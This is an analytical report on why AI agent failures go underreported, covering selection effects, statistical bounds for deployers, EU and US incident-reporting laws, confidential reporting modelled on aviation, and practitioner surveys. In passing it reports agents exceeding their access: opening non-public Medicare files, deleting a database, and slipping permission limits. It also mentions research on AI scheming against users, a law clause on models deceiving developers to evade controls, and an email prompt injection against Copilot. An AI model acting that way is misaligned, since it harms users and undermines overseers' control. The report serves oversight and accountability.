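Failures that produce an error are more likely to be detected. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that connects to several AI providers, argues that silent failures are scarce in issue trackers and postmortems because ordinary monitoring doesn't flag them, not because they are rare. This is plausible, but the catalogue has only two silent entries, so it can't show how common silent failures are.

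Whether a failure gets reported depends partly on who sees it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on X for cases of AI systems scheming against their users, notes that confidentiality may stop professional developers from sharing transcripts. Less technical users may not realise they have seen anything worth reporting.

Consumer fraud gives some idea of how low reporting rates can be. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer complaints organisation. At that rate, each complaint represents about 21 victims. The surveys behind the figure date from 2005 to 2017 and did not cover agents. But a fraud victim has lost money and has an obvious place to complain, so the reporting rate for an agent's faulty weekly summary could well be lower.

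The capture stage depends largely on a small number of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across. Richards and colleagues add that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the database, nearly all through English-language reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

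In an example from Mengesha and colleagues, a US chatbot's shocking answer spreads on social media, while a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. The credit model may harm far more people, but its victims cannot afford to pursue a claim and no journalist writes about it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that a failure passes a stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

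| Stage | Deleted database | Silently wrong report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Disclosure | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scope | 1 | 0.5 |
| **All six multiplied** | **about 0.18** | **0.00006** |

A deletion has about an 18% chance of being recorded in the incident database, while a wrong report has about a 1 in 17,000 chance. If agents delete 100 databases and write 100,000 wrong reports, the incident database gains about 18 records of deletions and six of wrong reports. The new records include about three times as many deletions as wrong reports, even though wrong reports were 1,000 times as common.

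Improving only one stage wouldn't correct this. If operators detected every wrong report, the chance of one becoming a record would rise only to 0.0002. If disclosure were instead as likely as it is for a deletion, the chance would be 0.0009, still about 200 times lower than for a deletion. The exact ratio applies only to this example, since Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate the chance of passing each stage. But the example shows how ordinary differences in reporting could reverse the ranking of two failures.

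### Why counts can rise when agents become no more dangerous

The number of new records depends on three quantities:

records = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm becomes a record.

If agents complete 100,000 runs, 0.1% of runs cause harm, and people report 2% of those harms, the database gains two records. It would gain four if agents completed twice as many runs, if runs were twice as likely to cause harm, or if people were twice as likely to report it.

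If agent use tripled and the chance of an incident being recorded doubled, that would be enough to explain the sixfold rise in the ROGUE-AI team's count of incidents that involved no attacker, even if the average run was just as dangerous as before.

To separate these quantities, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question in four parts: among whom or what, with what exposure, how many events, and in what period? The shop could ask, "Among refund requests that the agent handles without a clerk's approval, how many lead to a wrong payment each month?" To answer this, the shop has to count the requests as well as the wrong payments. A question such as "How many AI incidents were there this year?" leaves out the exposure.

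They then estimate harm and exposure separately. An authoritative reporting system is the best source. Without one, they construct a range from indirect evidence, and if that fails, they ask experts. When the evidence shows which way exposure and harm per exposure are moving, they assign one of four trajectories. The last column below shows each trajectory for a shop that starts with 10 wrong payments in 1,000 refunds.

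| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | The shop's next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | 30 wrong in 2,000 |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | 15 wrong in 2,000 |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | 8 wrong in 500 |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | 3 wrong in 500 |

"Mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should. In the example, the shop makes 15 wrong payments instead of 10, even though each refund has become safer.

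Mengesha and colleagues abstain from estimating a quantity if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also abstain from estimating a trend from database counts if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. When their sources conflict, they require experts to resolve the conflict, and abstain if the experts can't.

They applied these rules to wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Their evidence was about 60,000 searches by US federal agencies and a few documented wrongful arrests a year. They gave no classification because these figures are four orders of magnitude apart. Abstaining works when data is thin, but it doesn't reveal a kind of harm that never enters the data.

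Trends in harm are easier to estimate than the total number of harms because a constant reporting rate cancels out. Suppose a database gains 20 reports one year and 30 the next. If it records 2% of harms in both years, harms rose from 1,000 to 1,500. If it records 0.2% in both years, they rose from 10,000 to 15,000. The increase is 50% either way, although the totals differ by a factor of ten. But if the share recorded rises from 2% to 3%, there were 1,000 harms in both years.

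Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is often unstable, for example when a story goes viral. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for agents, describes two opposing effects. Public attention increases reporting, but AI incidents get less coverage as they become routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably the stronger effect. If so, the number of reported incidents could stay flat while harm grows.

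Self-driving cars are one of the few cases with good data on harm, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance the cars drove each year rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The researchers classify this trajectory as mitigating and give that classification a probability of 91%, based on rough guesses about the uncertainty in their figures.

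Even here, the exposure is hard to establish. In an April 2026 version of the paper, the researchers treated an industry figure of 145 million miles as a single year's driving, but they later treated it as a running total. In the April version, they estimated 78 million miles for 2024 and 156 million for 2025, with slightly lower crash counts, which meant the crash rate fell by only about 7%. The rate fell under both readings, but the size of the improvement depended mostly on how the researchers read one source.

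The April version also searched the AI Incident Database for matching crashes and found four in each year. Over the same period, mandatory reports nearly doubled and the rate per mile fell, so someone using only the database would have missed both changes.

### What a deployer can compute from its own runs

Public databases don't record how often an agent ran, but a deployer can count its own runs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends deployers' own audit data as the most direct source of such figures, along with logs of failures caught before they took effect.

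Suppose the shop checks n refunds and finds none wrong. If each refund independently has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of finding none wrong is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n.

After 300 clean refunds, the upper bound on the rate of wrong payments is 1%. A shop that makes 3,000 refunds a month could still be sending about 30 wrong payments a month. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean refunds.

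The calculation assumes that runs are independent. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector for silent failures in agents that extract information from technical datasheets. The detector raised no false alarms in 207 results, which would put the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 1.4% if the results were independent. But they came from only 25 claims, and if results for the same claim tend to be right or wrong together, the bound is about 11%. For the same reason, 300 refunds on one quiet night give the shop weaker evidence than 300 spread over several months.

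The shop must also choose the number of runs in advance. Even if the true failure rate is 1%, a shop that keeps testing until it gets 300 clean runs in a row will eventually get them.

A clean record also means only that nobody found a failure. If the shop's checks catch 30% of wrong refunds, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs is about 3.3% instead of 1%.

The same correction applies when the shop does find failures. If it detects six failures in 10,000 runs and catches 30% of all failures, the estimated total is about 20, or 0.2% of runs. With so few detections, the 95% interval is wide, from about 7 to 44 failures, even if the detection rate is exactly right.

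The shop could estimate the detection rate by planting known mistakes in a test. If it plants 50 wrong refunds and the clerks catch 15, the estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. The six detected failures would then represent a total of 13 to 34 failures, before allowing for the uncertainty in the count of six.

Planted mistakes may also be easier to catch than real ones. The datasheet detector caught all 50 planted failures in its main test, but the researchers had created them by withholding the tools that the detector's rules check for. The shop should test different kinds of failure separately, since a check that catches nearly every error message may miss many wrong amounts.

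Some alarms are false, so somebody has to confirm each one before adding it to the six. At the 26.8% rate Kraishan measured in trials without a planted fault, 10,000 runs with 20 real failures would produce nearly 2,700 other alarms, though some of these would reflect genuine tool errors.

Recent runs can look cleaner than they are because some failures take time to surface. The longest such delay in *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, June 2026) was 60 days, so an operator with similar delays shouldn't yet assume last week's runs were free of failures.

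The Good–Turing estimator, which dates from 1953, can estimate the chance that the next run will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen before, just as it can estimate the chance that the next animal observed will belong to an undiscovered species. The estimate is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If three kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 10,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run brings a new kind is 3 in 10,000.

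A developer who keeps checking the estimated probability of a new kind of failure, and stops testing when it looks low enough, will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same mix as real ones and that someone labels every failure correctly. The paper extends the method to cases where the two mixes differ in a known way and to automatic labels. The bound does not cover how much damage a new kind of failure would do.

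Repeated attempts raise the risk further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that divide a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at each stage. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task within 169 single-stage attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. An agent that keeps its progress and can retry many times therefore needs much more testing than one that starts over.

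### When the count has to start again

These calculations assume the agent will keep working under the same conditions. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that logs stop being representative after an undeclared change to a tool, the software that serves the model, or the model behind an unchanged name. Claude Code changed in three ways in about six weeks in spring 2026, so a customer counting runs over that period would have mixed several versions of the product.

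A new model may make different mistakes, and a new task may expose the agent to different hazards. A new permission can make a failure possible for the first time. If the shop raises the approval limit from £50 to £500, its 10,000 earlier runs contain no case in which the agent could have refunded a £380 sofa without approval, so n is zero for that failure.

The old runs can still provide test cases. But the shop would learn little by running each task once before a change and once after it, because results vary even when nothing changes. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task without a planted fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The shop needs to run each task repeatedly on both versions to tell whether the change made a difference.

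### Too few failures and too much severity

When routine failures go unreported, agents look more reliable than they are. The failures that do become public can also make a typical failure look more severe than it is, as with the complaints about coding agents. In the example with invented numbers, deletions are 0.1% of all failures but about 75% of the records.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) rates 83% of the incidents in its collection as critical or high in severity. It attributes this partly to reporting, because minor failures rarely reach court documents or regulatory filings, and partly to its choice of incidents with documented harm. It also classifies 19 of 36 public incidents as silent. Silent failures can therefore become public, but this count doesn't show that about half of all failures are silent, because the mix of recorded incidents depends on how they become public, as in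 the Agent Incident Registry.

*Quantifying Automation Risk* points to a method from the economist Charles Manski for calculating how much missing cases could change an estimate. Suppose 60% of reported failures are severe and half of all failures go unreported. The true share of severe failures could be as low as 30%, if none of the unreported ones are severe, or as high as 80%, if all of them are. If 90% go unreported, the range widens to between 6% and 96%, which makes the reported share almost useless.

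The effect on estimated losses depends on how someone uses the records. Suppose each of the 100 deletions costs £20,000 and each of the 100,000 wrong reports costs £50. The deletions then cost £2 million and the wrong reports £5 million, for a true total of £7 million. The losses in the 24 records add up to about £360,000, roughly a twentieth of that total.

The average recorded failure costs about £15,000. An analyst who multiplied this by the true number of failures would get £1.5 billion, which is more than 200 times too high. The shop can avoid this mistake by estimating the frequency and cost of each kind of failure separately. Public cases can help it estimate what a deletion would cost, but it has to get the frequency of wrong reports from its own runs.

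## What must be reported by law, and what confidential reporting could add

A deployer can't learn about failures at other companies from its own runs, and most public information about those failures exists because somebody chose to publish it. A legal duty to report could fill part of the gap, since it doesn't depend on a journalist's interest or a victim's willingness to post. The duties that exist in late 2026 are much too narrow to do this. They apply to certain uses of AI and to the largest model developers, most require a report only after serious harm has occurred, and the reports go to authorities that don't have to publish them.

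### The European duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems and sell them or put them to use under their own names. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that issues refunds for broken lamps is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

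The provider must report a "serious incident". In the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

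The report goes to the national authority where the incident occurred. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report within 15 days of when it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Even rewriting one of an agent's instructions might affect such a study.

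In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. Some providers must now report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include most companies that developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it. A company that builds a hiring agent on its own model would therefore report to the AI Office, while one that uses someone else's model would normally report to a national authority.

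Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Because Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until some systems legally count as high-risk. This is an inference from the dates, and an authority might read them differently. Older systems could stay outside the rules for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on sale when the rules for listed uses start come under them only if they later change substantially.

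The Commission has also been slow to explain what counts as a serious incident. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that autumn. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 19 November 2025, listed the guidance as in preparation. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

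The second duty, in Article 55, already applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

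The AI Office heard about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and about separate break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told them before the incidents became public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

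### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. As signed in September 2025, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

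The law lists four such incidents. Two involve a death or injury, caused either by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The fourth, which doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

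New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar developers and events to California's law but requires reports within 72 hours. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two laws cover only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure. However, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

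| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A national authority or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
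| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The state | 72 hours |

None of these laws requires the authority to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that in the EU, reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different bodies, which don't have to combine them. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty. Illinois has since enacted an AI law, SB 315, which may add one.

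### Three ordinary failures

Suppose the refund agent deletes the shop's customer database. Article 73 doesn't apply, because the agent isn't high-risk. The model's developer might have to consider Article 55 if it learned of the deletion and the loss amounted to serious harm to property. But nothing in the Act requires this shop to tell the developer. The loss is far below the thresholds in California and New York.

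Older EU and UK data protection rules are more likely to matter. Under them, accidentally destroying personal data can be a data breach. The shop would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The notice has to cover the data, the people affected and the remedy, but it needn't explain what the agent did, so an authority could receive many notices without learning much about agents.

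If an agent writes wrong reports about returned lamps for a week and nobody notices, no AI law requires the shop to tell anyone. That could be different for an agent that ranks job applicants. The Commission's draft guidance treats a large drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. A malfunction alone doesn't have to be reported, but if the agent had marked applicants down because of their ethnic origin, the provider might have to report a breach of fundamental rights once the high-risk rules apply. The time limit for reporting would start only when somebody became aware of the problem, so a failure that nobody notices never has to be reported.

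In the third event, a near miss, the agent queues 300 duplicate refunds, and a clerk cancels them before any money leaves the account. Nobody is harmed, so this isn't a serious incident in the EU. It wouldn't trigger the American laws either, even if a large developer ran the shop. California's rule on deceptive models comes closest to requiring near-miss reports, but it covers a rare and alarming kind.

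All three can teach other deployers something useful, and the only duty likely to apply is one that predates AI agents.

### A delay of at least ten weeks

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on the exact dates in June and August.

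European deadlines are a useful comparison, though they would not necessarily apply to an event in Australia. A five-day limit, like the Code's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, would have expired by 5 September even if OpenAI had learned of the event on 31 August. Under a 15-day limit, the notice would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the event on or after 26 August.

Neither limit would have shortened the month or more before OpenAI knew. Deadlines that start at discovery can reduce the delay before notice, but discovering an incident earlier requires someone to look for it and a record for them to examine.

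### What a useful report would contain

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include some of the necessary evidence, and that developers and deployers keep the rest in case an investigator asks for it. This is meant to protect private data and trade secrets without losing the evidence.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Full inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user and session labels |
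| System documentation | The exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation documents, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tool information | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do and what access it requires | Attempted calls, replies, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For a double refund, the logs would show whether the model sent the request twice or the agent software repeated it, the tool records would show whether the payment service had lost its confirmation, and the change log would show whether somebody had changed the retry rule the day before. Without these, a report would show only that a customer received £76 instead of £38.

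The Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, in which a malicious email led the agent to reveal private data, shows why public descriptions of incidents are often insufficient. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which from the public advisories, which makes it hard to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. They would want to see the model's written reasoning, although they warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

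Much of this evidence may be gone before anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If logs were kept for only 30 days, those of the Medicare event would have expired before August. Those from the start of the backup failure on Wu's system would have been deleted before anyone noticed the failure, which took 60 days.

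Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that can be extended for an investigation, with longer periods for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. That seems sensible for the refund shop, which could keep its payment logs for as long as customers can dispute a charge. Keeping logs longer can help explain failures, but it also gives them more time to leak.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is meant to make reports from different places easier to compare. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The European Commission says it is seeking to align its approach to Article 73 with the framework. Shared criteria would help people find similar incidents across countries. But they don't preserve the agent's trace, and even complete reports may leave the cause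 unknown.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Ezell and colleagues also call for confidential reporting channels. The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA tried to collect reports itself in 1975, but pilots had reason to distrust a scheme run by the body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the following year.

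A pilot who descends below the assigned altitude can write to NASA and explain what happened. Analysts read the report, may contact the pilot for details, and remove identifying information before adding it to a public database. If they spot a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can alert the people who can fix it.

A pilot who files a report gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still find that a violation occurred, but it will normally waive a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, acted unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years. These protections apply to the FAA's penalties, so they offer no general defence against a lawsuit.

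NASA warns users that people submit the reports voluntarily and that some groups or events may be more likely to produce a report than others. Like incident databases, confidential reporting would therefore not give deployers a failure rate, but it could reveal failures they would otherwise never hear of.

### How far the analogy goes

Aviation's approach to near misses transfers easily, because the person best placed to describe one is often the person who prevented it. A clerk who stops 300 duplicate refunds knows what looked wrong, how close the refunds came to being paid and which alert failed to go off. Such events seldom become public, but a confidential scheme could collect reports of them.

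Different agents also use much of the same software. If several shops separately reported that a payment connector had resent requests after a timeout, the scheme could alert the connector's developer without naming the shops, and one repair might protect thousands of businesses.

The clerk and a small shop have less incentive to report than a pilot, who can protect a valuable licence by filing a short report. The clerk has no comparable licence, and a small shop with no duty to report has no penalty to avoid. The shop mainly worries that customers will leave or that a lawyer will find the report, and a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't help with either.

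Evidence from agents is also harder to anonymise than a pilot's report. A pilot's account may be a few paragraphs long, whereas an agent's trace can contain customers' messages, source code and passwords. Software that removes this private information could also remove evidence of what caused the failure. When Wu's assistant invented a platform crisis, the trigger was a malformed character in copied text, which a cleaning program might delete.

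The shop may not have the full record anyway, because the model's developer holds some of it and another company may run the payment tool. Each company has commercial reasons to keep its part private, and no single regulator covers them all. The FAA can change a rule for every American airline, but shops, hospitals and banks all use agents, and their regulators have different powers and often little expertise in AI.

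Europe already has one protected channel, an anonymous reporting tool that the AI Office runs for people professionally connected to AI providers within its remit (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). They can submit a report, follow its progress and answer questions without giving their names. Anyone can use a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves.

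Both tools exist to support enforcement of the AI Act. They suit an engineer who believes an employer is hiding a danger better than a clerk who wants to report a near miss. ASRS also protects people who report their own mistakes, which anonymity alone doesn't do, since an employer might guess who wrote the report. It publishes what it learns too, and near-miss reports have little value to other deployers if only the regulator sees them.

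### The case against wider duties

The simplest objection to requiring a report of every minor failure is the number of reports. If 100,000 businesses each had one minor agent failure a month (an invented figure), they would have to file 1.2 million reports a year. Small companies would spend time on forms that nobody read. Ezell and colleagues already worry that regulators lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth, a problem that more reports wouldn't fix.

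Lawmakers could solve much of this by requiring reports only for certain irreversible or costly failures, such as the permanent loss of customer records, and leaving near misses to a voluntary scheme. They could also avoid duplicate reports, as Article 73 already does in some cases. When providers of some listed high-risk systems have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, it requires an AI report from them only for breaches of fundamental rights.

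A duty to report only known failures can reward companies for not looking for them. Suppose two shops run the same agent. One checks every refund and finds 20 mistakes, while the other checks none. The careful shop has to file 20 reports and looks worse. Requiring companies to keep logs and do basic monitoring would reduce the difference, but it would also raise their costs. Publishing the number of checks beside the number of failures would make the comparison fairer.

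Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can also discourage organisations from reporting incidents in full. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt a business more than a fine. A shop that depends on its agent might reasonably hesitate to report an incident to an authority that could issue such an order.

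Lawmakers could follow aviation's example and limit how authorities may use a voluntary report, while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. If the law also shielded the facts, a company could report a failure mainly to keep it out of court, leaving the customers it harmed worse off. This is a good reason to exclude deliberate conduct from the protection and to leave victims' access to the original logs unchanged.

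Companies can also object that detailed reports expose trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. This objection is stronger against immediate publication than against reporting to an authority. An authority could receive the full report, let the vendor fix the weakness, and then publish a shorter version. Present laws mostly lack that last step, so another deployer with the same fault may never learn of the report, even if it reaches the right authority.

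## What practitioners say about agent failures, and where their picture comes from

Few agent failures reach an authority or a news site, but the people who run agents see many of the others. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and received 306 valid survey responses from people who build them. The study is much more informative about how teams keep agents under control than about how often agents fail, and the researchers didn't ask where practitioners get their ideas about what can go wrong.

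### Who answered

The researchers found their first interviewees through professional contacts at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries and at smaller firms. All 20 teams had an agent in use, 14 in full production and six in a pilot. The agents' work included preparing insurance approvals, holding spoken conversations with customers and diagnosing faults in computer systems.

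The researchers advertised the survey at events about agents, in an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. Respondents could skip questions, and many did. Only 111 said what stage their agent had reached, and the main figures cover the 86 whose agents were in production or a pilot. Some questions had far fewer answers.

| Answer | Share | People who answered the question | Approximate number who gave this answer |
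|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 | 41 |
| It takes fewer than five | 47% | 60 | 28 |
| People check its outputs | 74% | 31 | 23 |
| Another model checks them | 52% | 31 | 16 |
| "Core technical performance" is the hardest problem | 38% | 29 | 11 |

Pan and colleagues conclude from the last row that reliability is the main difficulty in developing agents. But "core technical performance" also covers speed, growth in the number of users, and limits on computing power, and only 11 of the 29 respondents ranked it first. With so small a sample, the share of similar practitioners who would rank it first could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 56%. Five respondents ranked compliance and user trust first, and one ranked governance first.

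The interviews give a better idea of what teams find hard about reliability. In seven of the 20 cases, the team's tests covered too few situations, so experts had to review the agent's work. In five, mistakes increased as tasks became more complex. In five (some of them the same cases), older systems and their security rules limited what the agent could do.

Broken APIs are missing from this list, although they were the largest group of failures that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub. The interviewers asked about challenges, and an engineer who has dealt with outages for years may not think of them as a challenge, even if they happen every week.

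### Reliability through restrictions

Most of the teams made their agents reliable by limiting what the agents could do. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers set the main sequence of steps in advance. For example, an insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each step.

Short runs help because errors have less time to accumulate, and a person who checks the work after ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

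Teams also restricted agents' access. Six let their agents read data but not change it, and three kept theirs in an isolated copy of the system until the agents' work had passed checks. One team let its agent use production tools only through commands the team had built. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the agent's user, but reported that agents could get around these limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

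With read-only access, the refund shop's agent would recommend a refund and a clerk would issue it. With the third team's approach, the shop could give the agent a single command that refunds a named order up to £50, and no other access to the payment service.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on users' comments, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Two teams had a model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts then reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others. With the random sample, a team can find wrong answers that were rated with high confidence, which nobody would otherwise review, and estimate how many it misses.

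Human review doesn't catch everything. The insurance agent's mistakes may show up only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Changing the model can also invalidate earlier testing. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep an old model running alongside its replacement because newer models can break workflows built around the old one.

Teams may have loosened these restrictions since the study ended in November 2025, because newer models can work for longer without help. The researchers recommend treating their results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

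### What the survey leaves uncounted

None of the study's 13 main findings covers how many failures occurred, how many times teams withdrew an agent, or what teams did after an incident. The main figures also exclude retired agents. If a company shut down its agent because it had deleted a customer database, the company's answers would not be among the 86. The remaining agents may therefore look more tightly controlled than agents in general, since some that failed have already been retired.

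Surveys that fill this gap and explain their methods are hard to find. Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers how relevant each type of fault was, and Taraghi and colleagues asked which faults people had encountered. Neither survey gives the number of failed runs or total runs.

The interviews point to a gap in the public bug reports. Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own agent software instead of using a framework such as LangGraph, so studies of framework faults would not cover most of their code. These teams may be unusual, though, because about 61% of the survey respondents who answered the question used a framework.

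### Two claims about published cases

Published incidents are very likely unrepresentative of agent failures, because a deleted database is more likely to be made public than a report that is wrong without anyone noticing. They distort practitioners' picture of the risk only if practitioners' beliefs or decisions follow the published cases. An engineer could be alarmed by reading about PocketOS and still correctly believe that their own agent's most common failure is a lost connection.

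The usual psychological argument for the second claim is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names in which one sex had slightly fewer names, but more famous ones. Most people thought the list had more names of that sex.

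A nine-second deletion followed by a "confession" is easy to recall, much as a famous name is. But an engineer may more easily recall a failure that recently kept them at work until midnight than a stranger's lost database, so the availability heuristic doesn't imply that public examples matter more than private ones.

The heuristic's effect is easier to predict for silent failures, which rarely become public and which the people responsible for the agent often don't notice. Practitioners would therefore tend to underestimate them whether they learn from the news or from their own work.

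### Evidence that reading about incidents changes minds

The closest thing to a direct test is a classroom exercise described in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023). Students had an 80-minute session with the database at the start of a graduate course on AI and society. Each student browsed ten incidents and examined one closely. Teams of four then found an incident missing from the database and submitted it.

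Thirty students completed questionnaires before and after the session. The researchers asked which value was the most urgent to address in real-world uses of AI. After the session, more students chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the cause was the mix of cases in the database, which contained many self-driving car accidents and many cases of data misuse.

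If they are right, reporting influenced what these students considered urgent. But there was no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The students also ranked values rather than estimating how often things go wrong, and those who put safety first after reading about car crashes may have learned something true from them.

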